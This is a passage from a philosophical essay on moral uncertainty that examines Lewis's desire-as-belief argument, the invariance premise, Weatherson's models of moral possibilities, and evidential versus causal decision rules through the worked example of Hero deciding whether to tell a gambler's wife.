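### Whether learning A can change its value

The remaining premise is invariance. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that the thesis and invariance are compatible if we keep facts and values apart. They divide each possibility into two parts, the first containing all the facts that aren't about value and the second all the facts about value. They apply the thesis only to propositions about the first part, and assume that the agent's credences about the two parts are independent. When this agent learns a plain fact, such as that it rained, it learns nothing about what is good, so A and A° stay independent. "A or A°" is not a plain fact, because it has consequences for both parts.

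Hero's observers don't have credences like this, since her telling the wife is a plain fact that they regard as evidence about value. Bradley and List recommend giving up invariance for such cases. They say that if A is correlated with A°, we should expect to change our evaluation of A when we learn that A is true. They conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only where one of its premises is implausible.

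This is right about A but much less convincing about fully described possibilities, and the proof above uses invariance only for those. The observers are certain that if Hero tells the wife, it is good. So in every possibility they take seriously where Hero tells her, Hero does something good. If each of these possibilities is worth 1, their average is also 1, and additivity gives V(A) = 1 before anyone learns what Hero did. To get V(A) = 0.5, as the thesis requires, we would have to say that a possibility in which Hero does something good is worth less than 1 until we learn it is actual. Anyone who fixed the value of good things at 1 should reject this. An evidentialist should give up the plain equation instead, and a causalist has already given up additivity.

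Bradley and List defend their view with the example of a decathlete who is good at the high jump and poor at sprinting. She would like the scoring to favour high jumpers, but if she learned that she was going to sprint well, she might want it to favour sprinters. Her preferences among complete possibilities, including the scoring, would then depend on what she expected to happen. But she wants the standard of athletic merit to suit her, and an agent that just wants to do good presumably does not want morality to suit its own acts.

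Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance on different grounds. In Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, which Lewis was using, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. A tautology is no news, so its value is a fixed neutral point. Its value is also the average of V(A) and V(not-A), weighted by the agent's credences in A and not-A, so V(A) must approach the neutral point as the agent becomes certain of A. If you are already almost certain that you will survive the day, you won't be excited to hear that you will. Similarly, you might pay a great deal to make A true, but nothing once you know that it already is.

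These are natural things to say about news and prices, but Bradley and Stefánsson grant that only the numbers change. The agent's ranking of complete possibilities can stay the same. In the response, we fixed the numbers differently, by giving every good outcome the value 1 and every bad one 0. On this scale, the value of a tautology is the credence that the outcome will be good, and there is no reason for that credence to stay constant. Jeffrey's own view is also less clear than this argument suggests. Stefánsson notes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that both Jeffrey and James Joyce, a leading causalist, accept a thesis that implies invariance.

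Bradley and Stefánsson also object to Lewis's defence of invariance. They say that his fully described possibilities would have to include claims about their own goodness, and that this kind of self-reference often causes trouble in philosophy. Weatherson's evidential model doesn't seem to have this problem. Each of his possibilities is a set of plain facts together with a number for how good those facts are, so no possibility includes a claim about its own goodness.

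### Two levels of goodness or many

Bradley and Stefánsson think Lewis's proof fails, but they also think the desire-as-belief thesis is false if there are only two levels of goodness. Suppose you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, and both fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann were saved, and equally certain about Bob. You also find saving both about twice as desirable as saving only one. Under the thesis, your credence that it would be good to save both would have to be about twice your credence that it would be good to save Ann. But your credence about Ann is already close to 1, and no credence can be higher than 1.

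They consider several ways to avoid this problem. You could lower your credence that saving Ann would be good to 0.5, but then you would be no more certain of it than that a fair coin will land heads. With six friends in the water, you could be no more certain that saving any one of them would be good than that a die will land on six. Or you could deny that saving both is much better than saving one. If your credences were 0.9 for saving Ann and 0.95 for saving both, saving both would be only slightly more desirable than saving Ann alone, so once you had saved Ann, you would have little reason to go to much trouble to save Bob.

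Bradley and Stefánsson also explain that "twice as desirable" means you would be indifferent between Ann's certainly being saved and an even chance of saving both friends or neither. That preference doesn't seem irrational. The example doesn't depend on evidential decision theory, because a causalist will judge the results of saving one friend or two the same way. They conclude that every version of the thesis with two levels of goodness is false, whether evidential or causal.

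Weatherson, however, claims that his evidential model, which has only two levels of goodness, is consistent if evidential decision theory with bounded values is consistent. Both claims can be true because they are about different things.

Bradley and Stefánsson's target in the evidential case is V(A) = Pr(A°), whereas Weatherson's model has V(A) = Pr(A°|A). This difference alone doesn't protect Weatherson's model from the counterexample, because you would also be almost certain that saving Ann was good given that someone had saved her.

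The more important difference is in the meaning of A°. For Bradley and Stefánsson it says that it would be good for Ann to be saved. In Weatherson's model, given that Ann is saved, it says that the outcome as a whole is good. You might be certain that it is good to save Ann and still doubt whether an outcome in which Bob drowns is a good one. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 that the outcome is good if only one friend is saved, 1 if both are, and 0 if neither is. If Bob has a 0.1 chance of being saved, whatever happens to Ann, then

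V(Ann is saved) = (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55

V(both are saved) = 1

so saving both is nearly twice as desirable. Weatherson mentions that one can turn more or less any evidential model with bounded values into one of his by this method. It is much the same trick as the uncertain bar, and it has the same weakness. The credence of 0.5 is there only to represent how valuable it is to save one friend. If you had no doubt about the value of the outcome, you would have to invent some.

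Finally, Weatherson wants to show that no contradiction follows from his equation, and he says that two levels of goodness are a simplification. Bradley and Stefánsson instead want to know whether rationality requires people's desires to match their ordinary beliefs about what is good. Their example is a strong reason to think it doesn't, but it doesn't prove that an agent who really regarded all good outcomes as equally good would be inconsistent.

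The obvious solution is to let goodness come in degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that Lewis's opponents never needed the desire-as-belief thesis and that everyone should accept a *desire-as-expectation thesis* instead. A rational agent desires A to the degree of A's expected goodness:

V(A) = the sum, over degrees of goodness i, of i × Pr(the outcome is good to degree i|A)

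In the sailing example, an outcome in which only one friend is saved can be good to degree 0.5. The value of Ann's being saved is then 0.55, as before, without any made-up doubt. If the only degrees are 0 and 1, the formula reduces to the conditional equation. Broome says that Hume's followers and their opponents can both accept the thesis and still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately make an outcome good. Piller objects that Lewis's opponents still need some way to say that beliefs about goodness guide desires, and that this will closely resemble the thesis Broome gives up.

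Bradley and Stefánsson accept Broome's thesis but point out a puzzle. Learning A doesn't change any credence that is already conditional on A, so if the degrees of goodness stay fixed, V(A) can't change when the agent learns A. On Jeffrey's scale, however, V(A) has to change. They therefore let the propositions about degrees of goodness change as the agent's values change, much as Hájek and Pettit propose. This also lets them defend a version of the desire-as-belief thesis with many levels of goodness. But anyone who measures goodness on a fixed scale can keep Broome's thesis as it is, because V(A) then doesn't change when the agent learns A.

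Bradley and Stefánsson also show that a causalist can use the same formula with causal weights in place of the conditional credences. So whichever theory an agent accepts, it can consistently let its desires follow the amount of good it expects. It can go by the probability of good alone only when nothing else about the outcomes affects how good they are.

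## How to represent and revise beliefs about what is good

To work out how much good to expect from an option, an agent needs credences about how good the possible outcomes are. Decision theorists usually spread an agent's credence over possibilities that differ in their facts, such as whether a patient will recover. Hero also needs possibilities that differ in what is right, because she already knows the relevant facts about the gambler and his wife. Apart from what she herself will do, she is unsure only whether it would be right to break the confidence.

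### What a moral possibility has to settle

For Weatherson, a possibility specifies whether each claim that bears on the decision is true or false, including claims about what is good. It can leave out everything else, such as the weather in Peru, so Hero doesn't have to divide her credence according to such facts. He also assumes that only finitely many claims are relevant, which he calls a little idealised but plausible.

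Some of these possibilities are metaphysically impossible, meaning that things could not have been that way. Hattiangadi (2020) explains in *Moral supervenience* that the moral is widely held to supervene on the natural: if two things in metaphysically possible worlds have the same natural properties, they also have the same moral properties. So if it is right for Hero to tell the wife, it isn't wrong in any possible world with the same natural facts. Yet Hero gives some credence both to its being right and to its being wrong. Weatherson accepts that half of the possibilities in his simplest model are impossible, because each set of facts appears once as good and once as bad, and only one can be correct. Hattiangadi argues against supervenience, but Hero doesn't have to settle that dispute. She can have credences about impossible moral claims just as she can about wrong guesses at a digit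 of π.

A possibility could also specify less than this. In *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)*, Nissan-Rozen (2011) argues that a consistent account should use only credences in comparative judgements, such as that one act is morally better than another, without any degrees of moral value. He tries to build such an account by extending Leonard Savage's decision theory, but reaches a problematic result of his own. He concludes that it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an agent to reason its way to a complete moral theory. His main example is an agent whose moral comparisons go round in a circle, as Ursula did when she kept switching to the option that was more probably right.

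Bob Beddor has proposed an account of moral belief that does without moral possibilities. Roughly, a person believes something ought to happen if it happens in the possibilities that her actual preferences rank highest, given her beliefs about the facts. Schwarz, in *Noncognitivism, 'ought', and uncertainty*, objects that on this account someone who knew her own beliefs and preferences could never be unsure what ought to happen. He would rather spread credence over combinations of factual and moral claims, then explain how to project the result onto a world that contains only facts. He asks whether anyone has tried this, and Weatherson's 2018 slides contain something close.

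### The minimal model

In Weatherson's *minimal model*, a possibility is a pair ⟨d, m⟩, where d is a complete description of the relevant facts and m is the value of those facts, 1 if they are good and 0 if they are bad. The value of the possibility is m.

To translate the model into ordinary evidential decision theory, where possibilities contain only facts, we combine the two pairs that share a description. Writing Pr\* and V\* for the ordinary credences and values,

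Pr\*(d) = Pr(⟨d, 1⟩) + Pr(⟨d, 0⟩)

V\*(d) = Pr(⟨d, 1⟩) / (Pr(⟨d, 1⟩) + Pr(⟨d, 0⟩))

So the ordinary value of a description is the credence that the facts are good, given that the description is true. Suppose Hero's friends give credence 0.72 to the claim that she urges the gambler to confess and this is good, and 0.08 to the claim that she urges him and this is bad. In ordinary terms, they give credence 0.8 to her urging him and value it at 0.72/0.8 = 0.9.

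The two models give every option the same value. The ordinary value of A is the sum, over descriptions, of V\*(d) × Pr\*(d|A). For each description on which A is true, the Pr\*(d) in this product cancels the denominator of V\*(d), leaving Pr(⟨d, 1⟩) / Pr(A). These terms add up to the credence that things are good given A. The values stay equal as the agent learns more facts, because ruling out a description removes both of its pairs and leaves the proportions within every other description unchanged. Any contradiction in the minimal model would therefore be a contradiction in ordinary evidential decision theory with bounded values. The proportions do change, however, when the agent learns something about morality.

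### What a moral argument does to the minimal model

Weatherson's example has only one relevant fact. Let T be the proposition that the town council will close the main street to cars, and F the proposition that it won't. (The street is our addition.) Hero gives credence 1/4 to each of the four pairs. She then hears an argument by analogy that convinces her that it would be good if T were true, so she rules out ⟨T, 0⟩. If she conditionalises, she divides the credence of that pair equally among the other three:

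| Possibility | Before the argument | After conditionalising | After moving the credence to ⟨T, 1⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨T, 1⟩: closed, and things are good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| ⟨T, 0⟩: closed, and things are bad | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| ⟨F, 1⟩: open, and things are good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| ⟨F, 0⟩: open, and things are bad | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Total credence in T | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The value of T rises from 1/2 to 1, as it should. But Hero's credence that the council will close the street falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although she has heard nothing about the council. The fall can be larger. If she had started out 90 per cent sure that the street would close and 10 per cent sure that this would be good, the argument would reduce her credence in the closure to about 47 per cent.

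Worse, an argument that closing the street would be bad also lowers her credence in T from 1/2 to 1/3, because it removes ⟨T, 1⟩. Before a debate on the subject, Hero could therefore be sure that she would come away less confident that the council would act, whichever side convinced her. A reasonable person who foresaw this would lower her credence now, or suspect that something was wrong with her method.

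The method goes wrong because the minimal model can't express the lesson that closing the street would be good. Each pair gives only the value of its own facts, so if the street is open in F, neither ⟨F, 1⟩ nor ⟨F, 0⟩ specifies how good closing it would have been. The closest the model can get is "either the street stays open or things are good", which is true whenever the street stays open.

Weatherson's first remedy is to deny that people learn moral claims by conditionalising. He doesn't propose another rule, but an obvious one is to move the credence of ⟨T, 0⟩ to ⟨T, 1⟩, as in the last column of the table. Hero's credence in T then stays at 1/2, while the value of T rises to 1. Translated into ordinary beliefs and desires, this means that her desires change and her beliefs don't, which is what Hume's followers would say happened. Weatherson likewise notes that credences over pairs can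 be constructed from ordinary beliefs and desires, so a failure to conditionalise may be a sign that these credences are a mixture of the two.

He thinks this is only a weak reason for denying that they are beliefs, because we don't conditionalise on what we learn about our own place in the world either. At noon you may be certain that it is noon, and an hour later you are certain that it is one o'clock. Conditionalising can't produce this change, because it can't raise a credence from 0, but your opinion about the time is still a belief.

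*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* represents a change of mind differently, by letting the levels of goodness change with the agent's values. Suppose you think a Liberal Democrat win in the next British election would be very bad, but after hearing the party's leader describe its policies, you decide it wouldn't be so bad. The possibilities in which they win are the same, but they now belong to a higher level of goodness. A moral argument could likewise move T to a higher level without making it less likely. This is plausible for people who change what they want. But Hero was unsure whether a closed street would be good, and if the levels just follow her valuations, there was no fixed claim for her to be unsure about.

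### Valuing every description

Weatherson's second remedy is to put more into each possibility. Instead of a single number, m is now a function that gives a value to every description, including the ones that aren't true. With two descriptions and two values there are four such assignments, and each can go with either description, so there are eight possibilities. If Hero begins with credence 1/8 in each, her credences before and after the argument are:

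| What would be good | Closed, before | Open, before | Closed, after | Open, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only a closed street | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only an open street | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

The argument now rules out the last two rows, whatever the council does. Hero can conditionalise in the usual way, and her credence in T is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, the same as before.

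Her credence in T stays the same because she began by treating facts and values as independent. If she hadn't, a moral lesson could have changed her factual beliefs, and sometimes it should. In the original case, Hero's friends give credence 0.2 to Hero telling the wife and 0.5 to telling the wife being good. Since they are certain that Hero will tell the wife only if it is good, learning that it is good should raise their credence that Hero will do so to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The richer model gives this result. In the minimal model, the friends would learn nothing, because they already give credence 0 to the possibility that Hero tells the wife and that doing so is bad.

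The richer model is close to Bradley and List's. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* points out that Bradley and List's model contains claims about whether rain would be good, but none about whether it would be good for rain to be good. Hero doesn't need these second-order claims either.

The number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of facts. Three yes-or-no facts produce 8 descriptions, 256 assignments of value to those descriptions, and 2,048 possibilities. Five facts produce more than 137 billion possibilities. If moral truths are necessary, only one assignment can be correct, so nearly all of these possibilities are metaphysically impossible. Nobody could consider them one by one, but people don't do that with factual possibilities either. A moral theory can settle the value of many descriptions at once.

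### Differences that make no difference to behaviour

Weatherson is more concerned about another drawback. The richer model allows agents to differ in how they represent the world without differing in how they are disposed to behave. This conflicts with *functionalism*, the view that what makes something a particular mental state is the role it plays, including its effects on behaviour. Weatherson leans towards functionalism.

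Two of Hero's friends are evidentialists. Each has credence 0.2 that she will tell the wife, and each is certain that telling is good given that she tells. Given that she doesn't tell, the first has credence 0.375 that telling would have been good, and the second is certain that it would have been wrong. Their overall credences that telling is good, Pr(A°), are therefore 0.5 and 0.2. But an evidentialist values telling at Pr(A°|A), which is 1 for both. If they agree about everything else, they will make the same choices and accept the same bets about what Hero will do.

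How much this matters depends on which dispositions we count. Suppose both friends become convinced that telling the wife would be good. The first will raise his credence that Hero tells her to 0.4, as before, but the second will become certain of it, since he thought telling could be good only if she did it, so they will now bet differently. If the role of a belief includes how it changes in response to arguments, the friends had different dispositions all along. If Hero kept quiet, they would probably also say different things afterwards, for example about whether she had missed a chance to do good. A strict functionalist can reply that we can tell which moral claim someone has learned only by the behaviour that follows. Even so, we commonly credit people with opinions about whether acts that nobody performed would have been right, and it would be surprising if those opinions never affected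 what people said or did.

The drawback also affects mainly evidentialists. If the friends were causalists advising Hero about an alternative with a 0.4 probability of being good, the first would prefer telling the wife and the second would prefer the alternative, because the causal rule depends on the difference that an evidentialist can't use.

Weatherson mentions another possible drawback, which is that nobody yet has a dynamically consistent translation of the richer model into the ordinary theory, meaning one that continues to work as the agent learns. In the street example, the ordinary value of a closed street rises from 1/2 to 1 when Hero hears the argument, but Lewis's assumption of invariance requires the value of a complete description to stay fixed. Weatherson concludes that evidential uncertaintism faces a problem only for someone committed to both conditionalisation and functionalism,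 which he considers a very strong pair of commitments. He allows that somebody may build a third model that keeps both.

### What A° can mean for a causalist

In the minimal model, A° is the proposition that either A is false or things are good. We have seen that a causalist can't use this definition, and an example shows how badly it would mislead him. Suppose Hero has two options. She gives credence 0.2 to her doing A, which has a 0.1 chance of being good if she does it, and credence 0.8 to her doing B, which has a 0.7 chance. Then

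Pr(A°) = 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.82

Pr(B°) = 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.76

and the causal rule selects A, which is almost certainly bad. A gets most of its score from the 0.8 credence that Hero won't do it. If she became convinced that she would do A, its score would fall to 0.1.

On the counterfactual reading, A° says that things would be good if A were true. This avoids the problem, because A° is no longer automatically true when Hero doesn't do A. If telling the wife would have only a 0.1 chance of being good, whether or not Hero tells her, then Pr(A°) is 0.1. The richer model allows this reading because it gives a value even to false descriptions. But when an act could have several results, a possibility must also specify which of them would follow. The wife might leave her husband or stay with him, and the value of telling her may depend on which she would do.

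Williams investigates the counterfactual reading because Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek had suggested in 1997 that causal decision theory could rescue the desire-as-belief thesis. His proof that the reading is safe under imaging uses Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, on which "if A were true, X would be true" is true when X holds in the most similar possibility in which A is true:

1. Under imaging, the credence in X on the supposition of A is the agent's present credence that X would be true if A were.
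2. Put A° itself in place of X. The credence in A° on the supposition of A is then the credence that if A were true, it would be the case that if A were true, things would be good.
3. The second "if A were true" adds nothing, because when A is already true, the most similar possibility in which it is true is the actual one.
4. So the credence in A° on the supposition of A equals Pr(A°), as the thesis requires.

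Williams argues that causalists must choose between imaging and a version of their theory based on objective chances, though they often treat imaging as just one way of stating a theory they all share. For the two to agree, one's credence in a counterfactual would always have to equal the chance one expects its second part to have, given the first, and he argues elsewhere that no such equality can hold in general. Imaging then depends on which theory of counterfactuals is correct. In the game with the coin and the two sweets, the risk that imaging ignored was tiny, but Williams also cites cases from John Hawthorne in which one can be certain of a counterfactual although the relevant chance is only 1/3. In such cases, an agent that used imaging might choose an act that was more likely than not to end badly.

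A causalist can avoid this danger by not treating A° as a single proposition. Suppose that if Hero tells the wife, there is a 0.7 chance that the wife will leave and a 0.3 chance that she will stay. Hero has credence 0.6 in a moral view on which only the first result would be good, and 0.4 in one on which only the second would. The probability that telling her will turn out well is

(0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54

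To calculate this, Hero needs credences in the two moral views and the chances of the two results, but she doesn't need to know which result would follow. If an argument then convinces her of the first view, the probability rises to 0.7, and the chance that the wife will leave stays the same.

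## Working Hero's decision through

We can now apply the earlier questions together to Hero's choice, using numbers. She can tell the gambler's wife (A) or urge him privately to confess (B). Her credence that A is good is 0.5, but it is 1 given that she does A. Her credence that B is good is 0.9, with or without the condition that she does B. These credences come from Weatherson. We made up all the other figures about Hero, including her credence of 0.2 that she will do A.

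### Four rules

An agent can rank its options by their probability of being good or by the amount of good it expects from them. Either way, it can use its credences from before the choice or its credences conditional on making that choice, which gives four rules. We will try them on two versions of the case. In the first, the wife can still save the house, so telling her does 100 units of good if it is good, and a private talk does 10 if it is good. In the second, the savings are nearly gone, so telling her does 10 units if it is good, and a private talk does 20 if it is good. For now, we assume that an option that isn't good is worth 0.

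| Rule | A's good is 100, B's is 10 | A's good is 10, B's is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the choice (causal rule) | 0.5 against 0.9: B | 0.5 against 0.9: B |
| Probability given the choice (evidential rule) | 1 against 0.9: A | 1 against 0.9: A |
| Expected amount before the choice | 50 against 9: A | 5 against 18: B |
| Expected amount given the choice | 100 against 9: A | 10 against 18: B |

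Taking amounts into account reverses the causal verdict from B to A in the first version and the evidential verdict from A to B in the second.

The two rules that use amounts agree in both versions. The rule that uses credences before the choice favors A if A's good is more than 1.8 times B's (0.9 / 0.5). The rule that uses credences given the choice favors A if A's good is more than 0.9 times B's (0.9 / 1). So the two rules disagree only when A's good is between 0.9 and 1.8 times B's. The original case falls in this range because it assumes that all good acts are equally good. Hero should therefore estimate the amounts before she asks which kind of decision theory is right, because the estimate may make that question irrelevant.

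Possible harm widens the range. Suppose that in the first version, telling the wife when it is wrong to do so is worth −100. The causal value of A is then (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 100) = 0, which is less than B's 9. The evidential value of A is still 100, because Hero is certain that she won't tell the wife if doing so is wrong. She should rely on that certainty only if she is sure it applies to the choice she is about to make.

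### Acts and policies

*Egan and Agents* offers a test for cases in which evidential reasoning misleads. The agent holds fixed a feature that matters to the decision and is correlated with the act but doesn't causally depend on it. For Hero, an obvious feature is whether her trained judgement favours telling the wife. If it does, A is certain to be good. If it doesn't, A is good with probability 0.375, even if she tells the wife anyway.

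To see what follows, we can compare policies instead of single acts. Suppose that Hero's judgement selects A with probability 0.2, and that whether B is good is independent both of her judgement and of whether A is good. The probabilities that she does something good are

A regardless of her judgement: (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.375) = 0.5

B always: 0.9

A when her judgement selects it, otherwise B: (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.92

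The third policy is the best of these, and the first is by far the worst. But if Hero applied the evidential rule to the original numbers every time, she would follow the first policy. She would find that A scores 1 and B scores 0.9, so she would tell the wife regardless of her own judgement. A's score of 1 reflects a certainty that she has only when she chooses A through her expertise, not when she chooses it because of the argument about her record.

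In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a prisoner, John, who spoils evidence in a similar way. His captors have tossed a fair coin, and will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds a light flashes, which is green with probability 0.9 after heads and red with probability 0.9 after tails. If John sees red, he can pay a dollar to make sure that any later flash is red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always decides the same way when he sees red. His credence that they will torture him is 0.9 if he doesn't pay, but between 0.5 and 0.9 if he does, because the red light he sees may then be rigged. An evidentialist therefore pays, although paying can't change how the coin landed. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this result depends on a disputed view about evidence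 and memory loss. Hero's case differs from John's in that John takes comfort from having weakened a bad sign, while Hero would weaken a good sign and still rely on it at full strength.

An evidentialist comparing policies can accept all this and will also prefer the third, because the probability that telling is good, given that Hero tells the wife whatever her judgement is, is 0.5. The mistake was to use a credence about one kind of telling to evaluate another. Isaacs and Levinstein also mention Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, under which, roughly, an agent should do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the beginning of its life. Hero would presumably also have bound herself to the third policy.

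With different amounts of good, the best policy can change:

| Policy | All good acts worth 1 | A's good is 100, B's is 10 | A's good is 10, B's is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regardless of her judgement | 0.5 | 50 | 5 |
| B always | 0.9 | 9 | 18 |
| A when her judgement selects it, otherwise B | 0.92 | 27.2 | 16.4 |

When telling the wife could do 100 units of good, Hero should tell her even if Hero's own judgement doesn't favour it, since a 0.375 chance of 100 is worth more than a 0.9 chance of 10. Her reason is the amount of good at stake, not her track record. But if wrongly telling the wife is worth −100, the three policies are worth 0, 9 and 27.2, and Hero should go back to following her judgement. In the last column, she should choose B even when she is certain that A is good, because B is expected to do more good.

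The advantage of the third policy also depends on the independence assumption. Suppose instead that B is certain to be good whenever A is, and is good with probability 0.8 otherwise. B's overall probability of being good is still 0.9, but Hero's judgement no longer helps her do good more often, because she chooses A only when B would have been good too.

### Inquiring first

Hero might also put off the decision and find out more about whether it would be right to tell. Suppose that she could learn this for certain. Half the time she would learn that telling is good, and do it. Otherwise she would do B, which is still good with probability 0.9:

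(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95

The information is therefore worth up to 0.05 to someone who would otherwise always do B, and up to 0.03 to someone who would otherwise follow Hero's judgement.

The general result behind this calculation comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. As Skyrms sets out the argument, the value of choosing now is the highest average value among the options. The value of choosing after a free experiment is the average, over its possible results, of the value of the best option given each result. The second can't be lower than the first, because an agent that learns the result can always ignore it. Sepielli's *Should You Look Before You Leap?* applies Good's result to ethics. He sees no relevant difference between moral reasoning and gathering evidence, so he thinks more moral reasoning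 almost always has some value for the agent.

*Moral Uncertainty* calculates how large this value can be. The book uses "moral information" to mean anything that should change a person's credence in a fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition. In one example, the head of a foundation can spend $10 million either on preventing malaria, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, or on campaigns for cage-free eggs, which would improve the lives of 380 million hens. Her credence is 99 per cent that this improvement has no moral value and 1 per cent that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year per hen. The egg campaigns then have an expected value of 38,000 human years, so she should choose malaria prevention. But if she could first learn the truth about hens, there is a 1 per cent chance that she would switch and gain the equivalent of 3.7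 million more years. Perfect information is therefore worth 37,000 years to her, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's cost of $100 per year.

Real moral inquiry is less reliable. If Hero thinks the philosophical literature is right about such questions 90 per cent of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million. At 75 per cent it is worth about $300,000, and at 70 per cent it is worth nothing, because she would choose malaria whatever she read.

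Hero's margin is much narrower. Suppose she consults an adviser instead of using her own judgement, and the adviser is equally reliable whether telling is good or bad. If the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and recommends telling, the probability that telling is good rises to 0.9. That only makes its expected value equal to B's, so the advice is worth nothing. At 95 per cent reliability it is worth 0.025. Hero's own judgement misses 60 per cent of the cases in which telling would be good, but it is worth 0.02 because it is never wrong when it favours telling. In the version where A's good is 10 and B's is 20, even perfect information about A has no value, since she would do B anyway.

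Inquiry can also take more effort than it is worth. If the effort takes away 0.05 in the same units, inquiry is no better than always doing B. Delay also reduces the value of inquiry. If there is a probability d that neither option will still do any good by the time Hero has her answer, inquiry is worth 0.95 × (1 − d). This is more than the 0.9 from always doing B only if d is below about 5.3 per cent, and more than 0.92 only if d is below about 3.2 per cent. So if the gambler may well lose the house this weekend, Hero should decide without first reading about the ethics of confidences.

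Inquiry may also change the options. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would enjoy the novel less after reading a summary of its plot. If Hero asked mutual friends whether the wife ought to know, she might reveal the secret before deciding whether to tell.

Evidentialists face a more serious problem. Under the evidential rule, telling the wife now scores 1 and inquiring first scores 0.95, so Hero should turn down a free and infallible answer. According to *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, for evidentialists Good's result requires each possible answer to have the same probability whether the agent looks first or does a given act without looking. Hero's case fails this condition because she is certain that telling is good given that she tells without inquiring, but gives this a probability of only 0.5 given that she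 inquires.

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem with the same feature, in which an evidentialist pays a dollar not to find out what is in the opaque box. If she knew, she would take both boxes, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. They are fairly gentle with her because she is paying to stop her later self from making a choice she now thinks is worse. If she stays ignorant, she will very probably find the million. But if Hero refuses to inquire and tells the wife because of her record, she does something good only half the time. Once Hero calculates with policies, she no longer has a reason to refuse.

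Maher (1990) shows in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* that causal decision theory may also advise against a free observation when an act is evidence for something it doesn't cause and could affect the agent's later choices.

Hero can sometimes gain from reflection without learning any moral facts. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) study agents that divide an option into more specific versions and then work out how much they value each one. They assume that the agent's present valuation of the option equals the valuation it expects to have afterwards, and that the versions may turn out to differ in value. Such an agent expects to gain, because it can choose the better version instead of accepting an average. For example, Hero values a private talk with her friend at 0.9, but she could either give him a deadline for confessing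 or leave the timing to him. If she decides after some thought that setting a deadline is worth 0.95 and leaving the timing to him is worth 0.85, she can set the deadline and gain 0.05. When the effort of each refinement takes away the same amount of value and the expected gains shrink, London and Mohseni's rule is to stop once the next expected gain would be smaller than that loss.

The method only works if the agent can choose between the versions. Hero can't divide telling the wife into "telling because my judgement favours it" and "telling because of my record" and then pick the first, because she can't choose what her judgement favours.

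### Signs of misapplication

One sign that someone may be misusing the response is that the verdict changes as the agent leans towards an option, as the causal verdict did once Hero was more than 84 per cent confident that she would tell the wife. The agent can check for this by doing the calculation twice, with Pr(A) close to 0 and then close to 1. Pr(A°) goes from 0.375 to 1, so with no harms to consider, the verdict can change only if A's good is between 0.9 and 2.4 times B's.

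If it does change, she should ask where the leaning came from. If she has noticed something about the wife's situation, the leaning may reflect her expertise. But Sepielli imagines a doctor who has doubts about a prescription, takes a large gulp of coffee, suddenly feels confident, and writes it. Her patient's parents have no reason to be reassured by that confidence. Hero's growing inclination to tell is no better evidence if it comes from tiredness or from rereading the argument for A.

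Splitting a moral theory into two versions should not change the verdict either. If it does, as it did for Sophie under My Favourite Theory when she learned that utilitarianism comes in two versions, the agent is not going by the probability that each option is good. The agent can also make this mistake earlier, when it assigns its credences. If it gives equal credence to every theory on its list, splitting one of two theories raises that theory's total credence from 1/2 to 2/3, although the agent has no new reason to believe it.

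The remaining sign is a shift in the meaning of "good" between "best" and "good enough". *Moral Uncertainty*, for instance, mostly calls an option permissible only if no available option is more choiceworthy, so a reader who takes "good" to mean "permissible" is using it to mean "best". The shift can reverse the verdict even if the agent's credences stay the same. In the version where A's good is 100 and B's is 10, B is more likely to be good, by 0.9 to 0.5. But A is the better option whenever it is good, which has probability 0.5, while B is better only when it is good and A is not. Assuming again that whether one is good is independent of whether the other is, that has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Someone who recommends B as the option most likely to be best because it is more likely to be good has switched between the two meanings.

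## Whether wanting to do good means following moral probabilities

Every calculation so far has assumed that Hero cares how probable it is that her act is good. In the response, this assumption comes from the first premise, that the agent wants to do good. But that premise has two meanings, and on one of them Hero has no reason to care about moral probabilities.

### Two ways of wanting to do good

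Someone who wants to do good *de dicto* wants to do whatever is good, under that description. Someone who wants to do good *de re* wants the particular things that are in fact good, and needn't think of them as good. Suppose telling the gambler's wife is right, because her keeping her home matters more than Hero's keeping a secret. If Hero's desire is de dicto, she wants to do the right thing about the secret, whatever that turns out to be. If it is de re, she wants the wife to keep her home more than she wants to keep her word.

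The de dicto desire gives Hero a use for moral probabilities, because her credence that telling is good is also her credence that telling would get her what she wants. The de re desire gives her no such use, because if she knows that telling would protect the home, it would do so just as well whether her credence that telling is good were 0.5 or 0.05. She would still want to know factual probabilities, such as the probability that the bank will take the house anyway. So the response works with either desire when an agent's doubts are about facts, but only with the de dicto desire when they are moral.

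The "should" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. The response could be making any of three claims:

- Making B true is the best means to something the agent wants, which is to do good.
- The agent morally ought to make B true.
- An agent that makes B true is good, or at least blameless, for doing so.

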